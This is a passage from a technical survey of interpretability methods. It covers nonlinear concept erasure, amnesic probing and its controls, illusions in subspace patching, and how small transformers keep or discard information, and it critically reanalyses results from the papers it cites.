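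A researcher can separate the two routes by rerunning the layer that follows the edit with the output of its attention heads fixed at an average over many texts, so that the heads add no information about the feature. If a linear probe can read the feature after the MLP, the MLP must have decoded it from the edited vector. If the feature returns only when the heads work normally, attention is necessary, and a nonlinear probe of the edited vector can help show whether the heads decoded the feature from that vector or copied it from elsewhere.

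### Erasers for nonlinear readers

Matching the classes' covariances as well as their means still does not delete a feature. Let class 0 take the values 1 and −1 equally often. Let class 1 be 0 half of the time, and otherwise $\sqrt2$ or $-\sqrt2$ with equal probability. Both classes have mean 0 and variance 1, but they share no values, so the class can always be determined from the value.

Some erasure methods compute a larger set of features from the activations, such as squares and products, and apply linear erasure to those. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, object that this protects only against probes that are linear in the chosen features. In the example, an eraser that uses $x$ and $x^2$ would find that the classes have equal means on both features, so it would change nothing.

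Deletion requires the classes to have the same distribution in every respect. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, aim for this with a method called LEOPARD. It learns an orthogonal projection that keeps $r$ dimensions and makes the class distributions as similar as possible, according to the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(u,u') + \mathbb{E}\,k(v,v') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(u,v), \qquad k(u,v)=e^{-\|u-v\|^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

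Here $u$ and $u'$ are independent draws from one class, and $v$ and $v'$ from the other. The function $k$ is near 1 for points that are close together and near 0 for distant ones, so the formula compares closeness within the classes with closeness between them. The result is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

For the four points, projecting onto the diagonal line $y=x$ does this. One point of each class lands at distance $1/\sqrt2$ on one side of the origin, and the other two land at the same distance on the other side, so the projection removes the class information while keeping one of the two dimensions.

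On real data, LEOPARD has to remove many more dimensions. Saillenfest and Lemberger tested it on BERT's vectors for short biographies, erasing the person's gender and checking how well a classifier could still predict the profession. They got the best results by running an orthogonal version of LEACE first, because LEOPARD alone struggles with strong linear signals. They then applied LEOPARD, keeping 150 or 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions.

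Simai and colleagues use a neural network instead of a projection. An encoder $e$ turns an activation $X$ into a code $Z$ of 512 numbers, and a decoder $d$ reconstructs $X$ from $Z$ together with the label $C$ of the concept to erase. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the code has no need to carry it. Training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|X-d(Z,C)\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,C),$$

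where HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, is a kernel measure that is zero only if $Z$ and $C$ are independent. Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and $Z$ is independent of $C$, then $Z$ retains $H(X \mid C)$ bits of information about $X$, the most that any function of $X$ can retain while being independent of $C$. In the four-point example, it takes two bits to identify a point, and the class accounts for one of them. The position on the diagonal keeps the other, so the projection is already optimal.

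The table shows the accuracy of nonlinear probes on the biographies, in percent. The baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the more common gender.

| BERT's vectors | Gender | Gender baseline | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.4 | 53.5 | 80.0 |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9 | 53.5 | 65.5 |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1 | 53.5 | 54.1 |
| Autoencoder of Simai and colleagues | 54.7 | 53.7 | 72.3 |

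The autoencoder keeps far more information about the profession at a similar level of erasure. The comparison is approximate, because the two groups used different versions of the data and different probes. Simai and colleagues also trained five versions of each configuration and reported the one with the best trade-off. In their own comparison, at a gender accuracy of about 56%, the autoencoder kept profession accuracy at about 74%. Akbari and colleagues' method kept it at 56%, or 61% when it could also train on profession labels.

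Neither method works equally well everywhere. With vectors from Llama-3.2-1B, the autoencoder kept profession accuracy at about 81%, but probes still predicted gender correctly about 63% of the time. LEOPARD had trouble erasing dialect on a set of tweets in African-American or Standard American English. Even with 15 dimensions left, probes identified the dialect 57.2% of the time, against a baseline of 50%, and sentiment accuracy had dropped from 75.8% to 70.2%. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to the limits of projections when a concept is encoded nonlinearly.

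Some loss on the task is unavoidable whenever the task is related to the concept. In the earlier example, women made up 90% of the nurses and 10% of the surgeons. Let $J$ be the job and $C$ the gender. For any representation $Z$ that is independent of gender,

$$I(J;Z) \le I(J;Z \mid C) \le H(J \mid C) \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}.$$

The job carries one bit of information, and even a perfect eraser must lose more than half of it. The optimality proof avoids this conflict by assuming that everything worth keeping is independent of the concept.

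Using the autoencoder inside a running language model is harder still. When Simai and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-7B's final-layer vectors with versions decoded under the label "non-toxic", the model's perplexity rose from 3.44 to 2,807, a level at which its output is unusable. Decoding the vectors without changing the concept did similar damage, so the cause was reconstruction error. A larger code, trained on more positions, brought the perplexity down to 10.9.

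### When a probe finds nothing

The accuracy of gender predictions after erasure depends on the probe, so a score of 54.7% against a baseline of 53.7% does not by itself show near-complete deletion. Researchers have often tested erasure with the standard network from the software library scikit-learn, which has one hidden layer of 100 neurons. Saillenfest and Lemberger also used scikit-learn's networks. Simai and colleagues warn that such a small probe understates how much information remains. They used five hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained each probe three times from different starting points, and kept the highest accuracy.

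They also tried other kinds of probe on their erased codes. A support vector machine (SVM) with a Gaussian kernel learns a smooth curved boundary, and a nearest-neighbour probe copies the labels of the most similar training examples. The table shows the percentage accuracy in predicting the erased concept. The last two columns are for sets of tweets, where the concept is dialect.

| Probe | Biographies | Tweets, mention task | Tweets, sentiment task |
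|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the majority | 53.7 | 50.1 | 63.1 |
| MLP with four layers | 55.6 | 52.9 | 64.1 |
| SVM with Gaussian kernel | 54.3 | 56.0 | 63.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8 | 57.3 | 62.4 |

On the mention task, the MLP scores less than three points above the baseline, while the much simpler nearest-neighbour probe scores seven points above it. A researcher who used only the MLP would have underestimated the leak. No kind of probe is best in all three columns.

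Simai and colleagues then tested for dependence directly, without training a probe. They measured the HSIC between code and dialect on 20 separate samples of new tweets and tested whether each value was larger than chance would explain. With 1,000 tweets per sample, the test detected dependence in every sample for the unedited vectors but in none for the code. With 5,000, it detected dependence for the code in 13 of the 20 samples on the mention task and 10 of the 20 on the sentiment task, where chance alone would give about one. The mutual information between code and dialect is therefore small but not zero.

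Simai and colleagues also used MiMiC, an earlier editing method that gives one class of activations the mean and covariance of another. They applied it to Qwen's vectors to make toxic prompts resemble non-toxic ones, then trained new probes to tell the two apart. The probes were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 86.8% on unedited vectors and 50% by chance. MiMiC's map is invertible, so the edited vectors must still have contained the information the probes missed. When the researchers applied the inverse and trained new probes again, accuracy rose to 84.9%.

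An invertible map cannot change mutual information, so the edited vectors held as much information about toxicity as the originals, even though the probes scored only 71.3% on them. The map is affine, meaning that it multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant. The first layer of a neural probe can do the same, so it can undo the map. A network of the same size could therefore have scored 84.9% on the edited vectors too, but training did not find such a network.

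The gap between what a probe can represent and what it learns in training can be much wider than this. Suppose $n$ coordinates are each 1 or −1 at random, and the feature is their product. With $n=2$ this is the scrambled pair. All $n$ coordinates together determine the feature, but any $n-1$ of them carry no information about it. A ReLU network can compute the feature with about $n$ neurons, because it depends only on how many coordinates are negative. But with $n=20$ there are 1,048,576 possible patterns, and 10,000 training examples cover less than 1% of them. Gradient descent seldom finds the rule from so little data, and a nearest-neighbour probe does no better, since flipping any single coordinate reverses the answer.

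A researcher can test a probe's sensitivity by giving each text a random label, encoding that label in the activations as a product of two coordinates at a realistic scale, and checking whether the probe recovers it. If the probe misses the planted label, its failure to find the erased feature is little evidence that the feature was deleted.

### When a probe succeeds

A probe that beats the baseline on new data has found information about the feature, but it may be using information that has little to do with what the researcher erased. Suppose a researcher erases part of speech from BERT's vectors and an MLP probe can still predict it. The vectors may still contain a nonlinear code for part of speech, or the probe may simply identify each word and use what it learned in training, such as that "table" is usually a noun.

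*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks to detect such memorization. Li and Subramani's test with random labels for words, described earlier, follows the same design. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. They found that popular probes for ELMo, a language model that predates BERT, were not selective.

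Linear probes can also memorize. In 768 dimensions, a linear classifier can fit any labels for 769 vectors, unless the vectors lie in a lower-dimensional subspace or plane. If each word had one fixed vector, a linear probe could therefore memorize random labels for a vocabulary of 769 words. Whether a probe can memorize its labels depends as much on the amount of training data as on the type of probe.

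As in Li and Subramani's study, a probe that succeeds by memorizing words is still evidence against deletion. Low selectivity casts doubt only on the narrower claim that a code for part of speech itself survived the erasure. Testing the probe on words absent from its training data would check that claim directly, because memorized labels would not help with new words but a code shared by nouns would.

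A probe can also succeed by using content that the eraser was supposed to keep. In Qwen's vectors, the topic of a prompt alone predicts whether it is toxic with 71.4% accuracy. After Simai and colleagues replaced the vectors with decoded ones, new probes reached 77.1%. That is about 27 points above chance, but only about six of those points need an explanation other than topic. The right baseline depends on the claim. A claim that toxicity was strictly deleted would require 50% accuracy, which the eraser could reach only by also destroying information about the topic.

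## Whether the model uses the information: amnesic probing and its controls

A researcher can pass the erased activations to the rest of the model, rather than train new probes on them, and see whether the output changes. If it does, the model may have been using the feature; otherwise, the model may not use the feature even though probes can read it.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a procedure with controls and applied it to BERT. Later work has kept the procedure but found some of the reported effects to be much smaller.

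### How amnesic probing works

The researchers first train a linear probe to confirm that the vectors encode the feature. They then erase the feature with INLP, which projects out the directions of one classifier after another. Finally, they run the rest of the model on the edited vectors and count how many words it still predicts correctly.

Almost any damage to a vector can hurt prediction, so the procedure has two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions. If this hurts prediction as much as erasing the feature did, the drop is not evidence that the feature matters. The second restores the true label. Elazar and colleagues appended 32 learned numbers to each edited vector, using the same numbers for every word with a given label, and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the label can make up for whatever the erasure removed. If it does not, the erasure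 also destroyed something else.

In the main experiment, they edited the vectors after BERT's last layer, so only the output layer remained to run. BERT could see every word, including the one it had to predict, and predicted that word correctly about 94% of the time. The table gives percentages, and its last four columns show word-prediction accuracy.

| Feature (classes) | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Unedited | Feature erased | Random directions removed | Label restored |
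|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (41) | 76.0 | 738 | 94.12 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
| Fine part of speech (45) | 89.5 | 585 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Coarse part of speech (12) | 92.3 | 264 | 94.12 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
| Named entity type (19) | 93.5 | 133 | 94.00 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
| Start of a phrase (2) | 85.1 | 36 | 94.00 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| End of a phrase (2) | 83.1 | 22 | 94.00 | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

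Erasing coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on) lowers BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing 264 random directions lowers it by less than five. A probe detects phrase boundaries with 83% to 85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for guessing, but erasing them slightly improves BERT's word prediction. Across the six features, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the effect of erasure.

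Some of the restored scores are higher than 94% because the output layer gained an extra input and further training. Elazar and colleagues found that these changes add three or four points even when the vectors are unedited. Retraining might also repair some damage by itself, so a stricter control would compare true labels with shuffled ones.

"Amnesic Probing" repeats the experiment with the target word hidden, as in BERT's training. The unedited model's accuracy is then 57%. Erasing coarse part of speech reduces accuracy most on function words. Accuracy on conjunctions falls from 78% to 4%, but accuracy on nouns falls only from 43% to 34%. The edited model predicts "rotate" instead of "and", and "say" instead of "of". The larger drop for conjunctions makes sense if BERT uses part of speech to narrow its choice of words, because English has few conjunctions and many nouns.

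### The 2025 re-run

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the experiment for three of the features with INLP, mean projection and LEACE. The last two remove far fewer directions than INLP. Each cell gives word-prediction accuracy after erasing the feature, then after removing the same number of random directions.

| Method | Grammatical relation | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
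| INLP, original study | 7.05 / 12.31 | 12.31 / 56.47 | 61.92 / 89.65 |
| INLP, re-run | 8.74 / 4.67 | 14.60 / 4.86 | 72.95 / 90.21 |
| Mean projection | 79.49 / 93.98 | 65.39 / 93.85 | 86.87 / 94.05 |
| LEACE | 86.82 / 93.71 | 70.96 / 94.01 | 90.18 / 93.95 |

In the re-run, random removal did more damage than INLP for grammatical relations, so by the procedure's rule, the INLP experiment gives no evidence that BERT uses them. The same is true of fine-grained part of speech, although in the original study INLP did 44 points more damage than random removal.

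Erasure with LEACE again supports the conclusion that BERT's output layer uses these features, but the effects are smaller. Erasing grammatical relations caused an 87-point drop with INLP and causes a seven-point drop with LEACE. For coarse part of speech, the gap between erasure and its random control falls from 28 points to under four. Fine part of speech has the largest remaining effect, at 23 points. The original drops were therefore a badly misleading measure of how much the layer uses these features.

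The random control in the INLP re-run is also flawed. For grammatical relations, it removed 779 random directions from a space of 768 dimensions. These almost certainly span the whole space, so every word ends up with the same vector and BERT makes the same prediction every time. The control's score of 4.67% is probably the score for that constant prediction, since the same figure appears in two hidden-word experiments that removed 820 and 900 random directions. INLP's own directions overlapped and left part of the space intact, so the control destroyed more than the erasure did. The control's lower score therefore does not show that grammatical relations are unimportant, and INLP removed too much for any comparison to be informative.

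Removing random directions may be too weak a control for LEACE. A random direction carries an average share of the variation between vectors, while the directions that separate grammatical classes probably carry more. With the target word hidden, the average cosine between the original and edited vectors was 0.97 after removing 41 random directions, 0.89 after erasing grammatical relations with LEACE, and 0.81 after mean projection. A control that moved the vectors as far as LEACE does would be a stricter test.

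For grammatical relations, the original output layer scores 79% after mean projection and 87% after LEACE, although a retrained linear layer could do equally well on either set of vectors. This gap suggests how much of the effect is unrelated to missing information. At least some of the lost accuracy must come from the output layer receiving vectors it did not learn to handle. Restoring the labels and retraining brings both methods to about 97% on all three features.

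### Erasing at one layer at a time

Even if erasing a feature just before the output layer makes no difference, earlier layers may have used it. Elazar and colleagues therefore also erased features at earlier layers and then ran the remaining layers of BERT.

Elazar and colleagues first checked whether later layers recovered the erased feature. When BERT could see all the words and they erased coarse part of speech at any of the first seven layers, new probes on later layers scored 6 to 13 points below their usual accuracy. After erasure in the upper layers, the probes scored 17 to 46 points below it. When the target word was hidden, the pattern reversed. Erasure at layer 2 left probes on all later layers at 33% to 42% accuracy, close to the 32% that guessing achieves. This is probably because a visible word's vector still identifies the word, so later layers can work out its part of speech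 again, whereas BERT has to infer a hidden word's part of speech from the context. The researchers also left BERT's special markers at the start and end of each text unedited, so attention could have copied information back from them.

The layer where erasure lowers performance most also depends on whether the word is visible. For visible words, erasing coarse part of speech had the largest effect at layer 11, where it lowered performance by 41 points more than the random control did. For hidden words, the effect was largest around layer 3 and at layer 12. Erasing phrase boundaries had no effect after the last layer in the main experiment, but it had some effect in layers 5 to 7 when the word was hidden.

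In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues repeated the visible-word experiment one layer at a time. Erasing part of speech with LEACE changed BERT's predictions only mildly before layer 8 and most at layer 11. Erasing it with INLP had the largest effect at layer 6. Elazar and colleagues' INLP curve peaks at layer 11 after subtracting the random control, so the control seems to have removed much of the damage unrelated to part of speech. Linear probes read part of speech best in earlier layers, so the layer where a feature is easiest to read need not be the layer where erasing it changes predictions most.

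### Erasing at every layer

If later layers can rebuild an erased feature, a researcher can erase it again at each block. Belrose and colleagues call this concept scrubbing. They applied it to part of speech in the LLaMA and Pythia models, editing the normalized vectors that each block reads. They fitted the edits on about four million tokens, labeled by an automatic tagger, and tested them on another four million.

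The table gives the average loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. SAL is an older linear eraser that does not account for correlations between directions. The last column shows the loss of a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

| Model | Unedited | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
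| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Random erasure barely changes the loss, while LEACE multiplies it by at least 2.5. Belrose and colleagues call this strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. They also note that using SAL alone would have led them to overestimate the effect, because SAL damages more of the other content.

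The same objection applies to LEACE, at least for Pythia. Three of the four edited Pythia models do worse than the predictor that uses only token frequencies. A model that had only lost some information about the preceding words could still match that predictor by falling back on frequencies. The edited models must therefore be making confident mistakes, presumably because small disturbances at every layer add up to inputs unlike those in training. These disturbances cause some of the increase, but the table can't be used to determine how much.

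A direct check for this kind of damage is to test the edited model on a task that does not need the feature. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) does this for transformers trained to translate from English to Japanese. After scrubbing syntactic features from the encoder, the study used a linear classifier to translate single content words from the encoder's vectors, which requires no syntax. Accuracy fell only slightly. The study also confirmed, with probes on the encoder's last layer, that the syntactic features were no longer linearly readable. Neither check rules out disturbance in the layers that produce the translation, but together they make a large effect on full sentences easier to interpret.

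### Brackets: readable but unused?

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) trained small two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer, on a task whose requirements are known exactly: balanced brackets of 20 or more types. The nesting depth is the number of brackets still open, so in "([{}])" the depth after each bracket is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. To choose the right closing bracket, a model needs to know the type of the most recent bracket still open, called the top of the stack, but not the nesting depth.

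Linear probes nevertheless recovered depth from the residual stream. In four harder versions of the task, they explained 71% to 89% of the variance in depth, but removing the probe's directions did not reduce accuracy. The researchers also probed for distance, the number of steps between two brackets in the tree that describes the nesting. Removing two distance directions from the 64-dimensional stream had no effect, while removing two random directions reduced accuracy by about 20 points.

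The top of the stack appears in the second layer's attention, where a closing bracket puts about 98% of its attention weight on the matching opening bracket. When the researchers blocked that single connection, accuracy on brackets at least ten positions apart fell by 97 points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random connection.

The researchers tested depth and distance by editing the residual stream, but tested the top of the stack by blocking attention, so the apparent separation between readable and used information may partly reflect the different methods. In their appendix, they also test the top of the stack by editing the stream. A linear probe reads it with 100% accuracy, but removing the probe's directions has a much smaller effect than blocking attention. If a small effect of removal meant that a variable was unused, the top of the stack would look largely unused as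 well.

Timing is a possible explanation. The probes read the stream after the last block, when attention has already found the matching bracket. If Sharma and colleagues also removed the directions at that point, the edit came too late to affect the search. Another of their experiments supports this explanation. When they removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys, which determine where attention goes, the attention weight on the matching bracket fell by 78 to 89 points. They conclude that attention probably does use this geometry.

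The distance result is weak because the distance probe's predictions on ordinary test data had a larger squared error than always guessing the average. Removing the probe's top directions may therefore have left most of the information about distance in place. The depth result is stronger, but it shows only that later computation does not need the removed directions at the point where the researchers removed them.

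### Function vectors: used but unreadable?

The opposite mismatch would be a feature that affects the output even though no probe can read it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) looks for this using function vectors. The paper computes each vector by averaging a model's activations over prompts with worked examples of a task, such as naming capitals, and subtracting the average over prompts without examples. Adding the vector to the residual stream can make the model perform the task on a prompt without examples.

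Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models, for 72 combinations. To see whether the answer was readable before steering, he applied the unembedding to the unsteered stream at each layer (the logit lens) and counted how often the right token was among the top ten. In ten combinations, steering succeeded although the logit lens found the answer less than 10% of the time at every layer. With the best prompt template, steering made base Llama-3.1-8B name the right capital 88% of the time, while the logit lens never found it more than 5.6% of the time.

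Nadaf then trained MLP probes with 1,024 hidden neurons, each paired with a control probe trained on shuffled answers. The MLP probes recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. The clearest case was the first letter of a word in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, where the lens scored 8%, the MLP probe 91%, and its control 35%. In those five cases, then, the information was present in a form that the unembedding cannot read. None of the decoders he tried recovered the answer in the other five.

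Steering gives a reason to doubt his suggestion that some of those five lack decodable information altogether. A function vector is the same for every input, so it adds no information about which country a prompt mentions. If the steered model names capitals more accurately than any guess that ignores the country, the unsteered activations across all positions at that layer must already have held enough to determine the answer, because the rest of the model, with a constant vector added, decodes it from them.

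The five cases are also individually weak. Three concern the colours of objects, where a handful of answers covers most of the test and the control probe scored higher than the real one. The control therefore can't show whether a probe works or has learned only which colours are common. The MLP probes also fail on some tasks where the much simpler lens succeeds. For past tenses in the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, the lens finds every answer and the MLP probe finds none. Nadaf tested the probes on words that were not in their training data, and a past tense usually belongs to a single verb, so the required answer may not have appeared in training either.

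The scoring also differs. Steering counts as a success if the answer appears anywhere in the next few tokens, usually up to five, but a decoder has to identify the answer's first token immediately. In the first-letter task, a single letter can easily appear by chance inside other words. Nadaf's results are good evidence that the logit lens misses information the model can use, but poor evidence that a better probe would miss any of it.

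Amnesic probing starts from the claim by Elazar and colleagues that if a probe does no better than chance, the model cannot be using the information. This is true if no predictor of any kind can do better, but it can be false if only linear probes fail, as the scrambled pair $a$ and $b$ showed. A researcher who drops every feature that fails a linear probe will never test features that the model may use but a linear probe cannot detect.

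### When erasure has no effect

The most common reason to distrust a null result is that the erasure was incomplete, as when BERT recovered part-of-speech information after erasure in the first seven layers. A null result in that case would show only that BERT does not need the original encoding at the layer where it was erased. Probing the later layers of the edited run is an easy way to check for this. If the feature has returned, the experiment has not tested whether the model needs it.

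The model may also store several copies of $Y$. Suppose the stream stores $Y$ along two directions, and the output depends on the average of the two readings. Erasing either copy alone halves the margin between the right answer and the wrong one but leaves its sign unchanged, so accuracy stays the same. A researcher who erased one copy at a time and measured only accuracy would conclude that the model uses neither. Measuring the change in the model's probabilities would reveal the effect.

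Sharma and colleagues found a real case of this when they trained four small transformers to make a verb agree with its subject. In three of them, blocking the second layer's attention from verb to subject reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth also received the subject's number through the first layer, and failed only when the researchers blocked both connections.

Later components can compensate even when they hold no copy of the information in the normal run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite a 2023 finding by McGrath and colleagues that some components of large language models are normally inactive but take over when a researcher disables another component. The output then changes little, even though the model normally uses the disabled component.

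A null result can also come from erasing a feature at the wrong layer or position. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) uses a task that BERT cannot solve without grammatical number. To prefer "goes" to "go" in "The boy that holds the keys [hidden] to the movies", BERT must know that "boy" is singular. Linear probes can read a noun's number almost perfectly at every layer. Erasing number at different layers and positions showed that it passes from the noun to the verb between layers 3 and 8, mostly through other words in the sentence.

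Erasing the noun's number at layer 10 should therefore do little, because the information has already reached the verb's position. Erasing it only at the noun and the verb at layer 5 could also have little effect, because some of the information is at other words at that layer. Lasri and colleagues also found that BERT encodes number along different directions for nouns and for verbs, so an eraser fitted to nouns can leave the verb's number intact. A researcher who made any of these choices could find no effect and conclude that BERT does not use number, even though the task cannot be solved without it.

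### When erasure has an effect

A large effect may come from damage to something other than the erased feature. The random control and the restored label guard against this, but they may not detect damage to a correlated feature. In the earlier example of nurses and surgeons, LEACE erases gender, $g$, by changing the job coordinate from $t$ to $t - 0.8g$. If a later component reads only the job coordinate, its output changes even though it never used gender.

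Removing a random direction in a large space would rarely disturb the job coordinate this much, so the random control suggests that the effect is specific to gender. Restoring the label does not expose the error either, because a retrained layer that receives $g$ again can add $0.8g$ and recover $t$ exactly. Both controls therefore support the false conclusion that the model uses gender.

Makelov and colleagues describe a different way to get a misleading effect. They studied activation patching, in which a researcher runs the model on one text but replaces some of its activations with those from another. In subspace patching, the researcher replaces only the component along a chosen direction $v$. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the activations for two texts, the patched activation is

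$$x_B + \big(v\cdot x_A - v\cdot x_B\big)\,v .$$

Suppose the two texts differ along a direction $d$ that no later component reads. Let $m$ be a dormant direction, perpendicular to $d$, which could change the output but has the same value for both texts. Neither direction carries the feature to the output. But take $v = (d+m)/\sqrt2$, and let $s$ be the difference between the texts along $d$. Patching along $v$ then adds

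$$\tfrac12\, s\,(d+m)$$

to the activation. Later components ignore the part along $d$ and respond to the part along $m$. The output changes as though the researcher had found the place where the model stores the feature, when in fact the patch has created a connection that the model does not normally use.

Patching the whole activation exposes the illusion, because $m$ then keeps its normal value and the output does not change. Makelov and colleagues found a real example using sentences that name two people, where the model must predict which one receives something. Patching along a direction in one MLP, found by gradient descent, reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that patching the entire MLP instead increased the preference by 8%. Checking the size of the patched activation would not have revealed the illusion, since a patch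 along one direction is never larger than the whole difference between the two activations. *Whose Effect Is It?* also mentions a reply by Wu and colleagues, who hold that such effects can still be meaningful.

Makelov and colleagues expect these illusory directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components, and think the residual stream is less prone to them. The risk there is not zero, and the same algebra applies to erasure. If an activation has the value $s$ along $d$ and zero along the dormant direction $m$, projecting out $v$ subtracts $\tfrac12 s(d+m)$. This leaves $-\tfrac12 s$ along $m$, so the erasure adds a component that the original activation did not have.

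INLP can have this problem because a classifier's weight vector can point partly along directions where the class means do not differ, as in the four-point example. Mean projection and LEACE move activations only along the differences between class means, so if the means do not differ along $m$, neither method changes activations along $m$.

A more general problem with erasure is that it usually gives the model a vector that is neither singular nor plural, which ordinary text may never produce. A counterfactual edit instead changes the encoding from singular to plural, and so tests causal use directly. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) compares the two approaches by how completely they change the target feature and how well they preserve other features. Every method showed a tradeoff between the two, but counterfactual edits were more complete and more reliable overall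 than erasure. The most reliable edits also had the most consistent effects on the model's behaviour. Counterfactual edits also let researchers predict the specific error the model should make. For example, after a switch from singular to plural, BERT should give "go" a higher probability than "goes". General damage might lower the probability of both verbs, but it would be unlikely to reverse their ranking consistently across sentences.

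## Suppression and deletion in small models with known features

In the bracket transformers of Sharma and colleagues, the rules of the task determined which variables a model needed. Researchers who generate all the data themselves also know what every input contains, so they know what a probe or an edit should find. Some test whether a network drops information within a single forward pass once that information is no longer useful. Others train a network further until it stops reporting a feature, and then look for the feature inside the network. Further training changes the weights, so the second kind of experiment compares two networks on the same input. It provides little evidence about how the residual stream changes from layer to layer in either network.

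### A coin that stops mattering

A small informal experiment from 2026 trained toy transformers on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each move. A random "coin" affected the tokens for part of the sequence and then became irrelevant to the rest. The coin stayed readable from the residual stream long afterwards, although a model that kept only what it needed would have dropped it once it became irrelevant.

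The researcher then erased the coin with mean projection. This sharply raised the loss while the coin still mattered, but had no effect once the coin had become irrelevant. The first result is a useful control because it shows that the edit can reach an encoding the model relies on. The second is weak evidence that the erasure was complete, because the coin was irrelevant by design and a well-trained model's loss should stay the same even if the edit left some of the encoding behind.

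When a sequence contained only one coin, narrowing the residual stream did not remove it. When sequences contained many coins, the narrower models lost the older ones first, even though all of these coins were equally useless by then.

This is one informal study of toy models. Its probes show that a single coin survives, but their failure to read an old coin does not show that the model deleted it. Age is also hard to separate from distance, because an older coin lies further back in the text.

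### Attention and the pressure to compress

A model can keep information that doesn't affect its output because the training loss depends only on the output. The model also applies the same weights at every position, so a head that copies the coin to positions where it matters will keep copying it to later ones, unless training adds a mechanism that detects when the coin no longer matters.

Attention also makes the width of the stream a poor limit on memory. The coin's effects on the early tokens remain in the context, and a head at a late position can infer the coin from them again. The researcher thought this was likely why narrowing alone had failed. A simpler possibility is that even a narrow stream may have had room for one yes-or-no fact, which needs only one direction. Blocking attention from late positions to the early tokens would help separate the two explanations. Another test,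 suggested by the researcher, is to repeat the experiment with a state-space model, which has to carry everything forward in a state of fixed size.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that training a transformer to predict the next token doesn't guarantee that the vector at each position summarizes the past. A recurrent network must compress the past into its state, but a transformer's memory grows with the text, and attention can look up earlier tokens at any point.

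They add a second training objective, in which a small network predicts the transformer's next final-layer vector from the current one and the next token. They prove that if both kinds of prediction are perfect, each vector holds everything about the past that matters for the future. Their definition doesn't limit what else a vector can hold, so even one that recorded the entire text would satisfy it. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect deletion, although they report more compact representations in practice.

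### What small transformers keep of the past

The coin experiment extends one that Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) reported in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. A belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer assigns to the hidden states after seeing the tokens so far. If $\eta$ is the current belief state, written as a row vector, and $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ while emitting token $x$, then the belief state after seeing $x$ is

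$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf 1},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones.

Two belief states can agree about the next token and still differ about later ones. In a process that repeats the cycle 0, 1, random bit, an observer who has seen nothing expects 0 and 1 equally. So does an observer who has just seen 1 and then 0, because the next token must be either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. But if the next token is 0, the second observer knows that a 1 will follow, while the first gives a 1 a probability of two thirds. A transformer could therefore merge the two belief states in its last layer without harming its prediction at that position.

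For a process with three hidden states, Shai and colleagues recovered the belief states by linear regression from the final layer's 64-dimensional residual stream. For another process, which emits two random bits and then their XOR, they could not recover the belief states from any single layer, only from the concatenated vectors of all layers. They suggest that a model can lose distinctions before the unembedding if it doesn't need them to predict the next token. Because the regression was linear, however, it could have missed a nonlinear encoding of those distinctions in the final layer.

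*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes a case where compression starts in the first attention block. Transformers with one or two layers were trained on random walks over a grid that must reach an endpoint after 20 steps. Predicting the rest of a walk requires only the current position and the time, so the order of the earlier moves is irrelevant.

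In these models, a head attends almost equally to all previous moves, so it computes their average. This average is the position divided by the number of steps, and it does not depend on the order of the moves. Two coordinates for position and one for time explained 86% to 99% of the variance in the residual stream after attention, so the order of moves can account for little of it.

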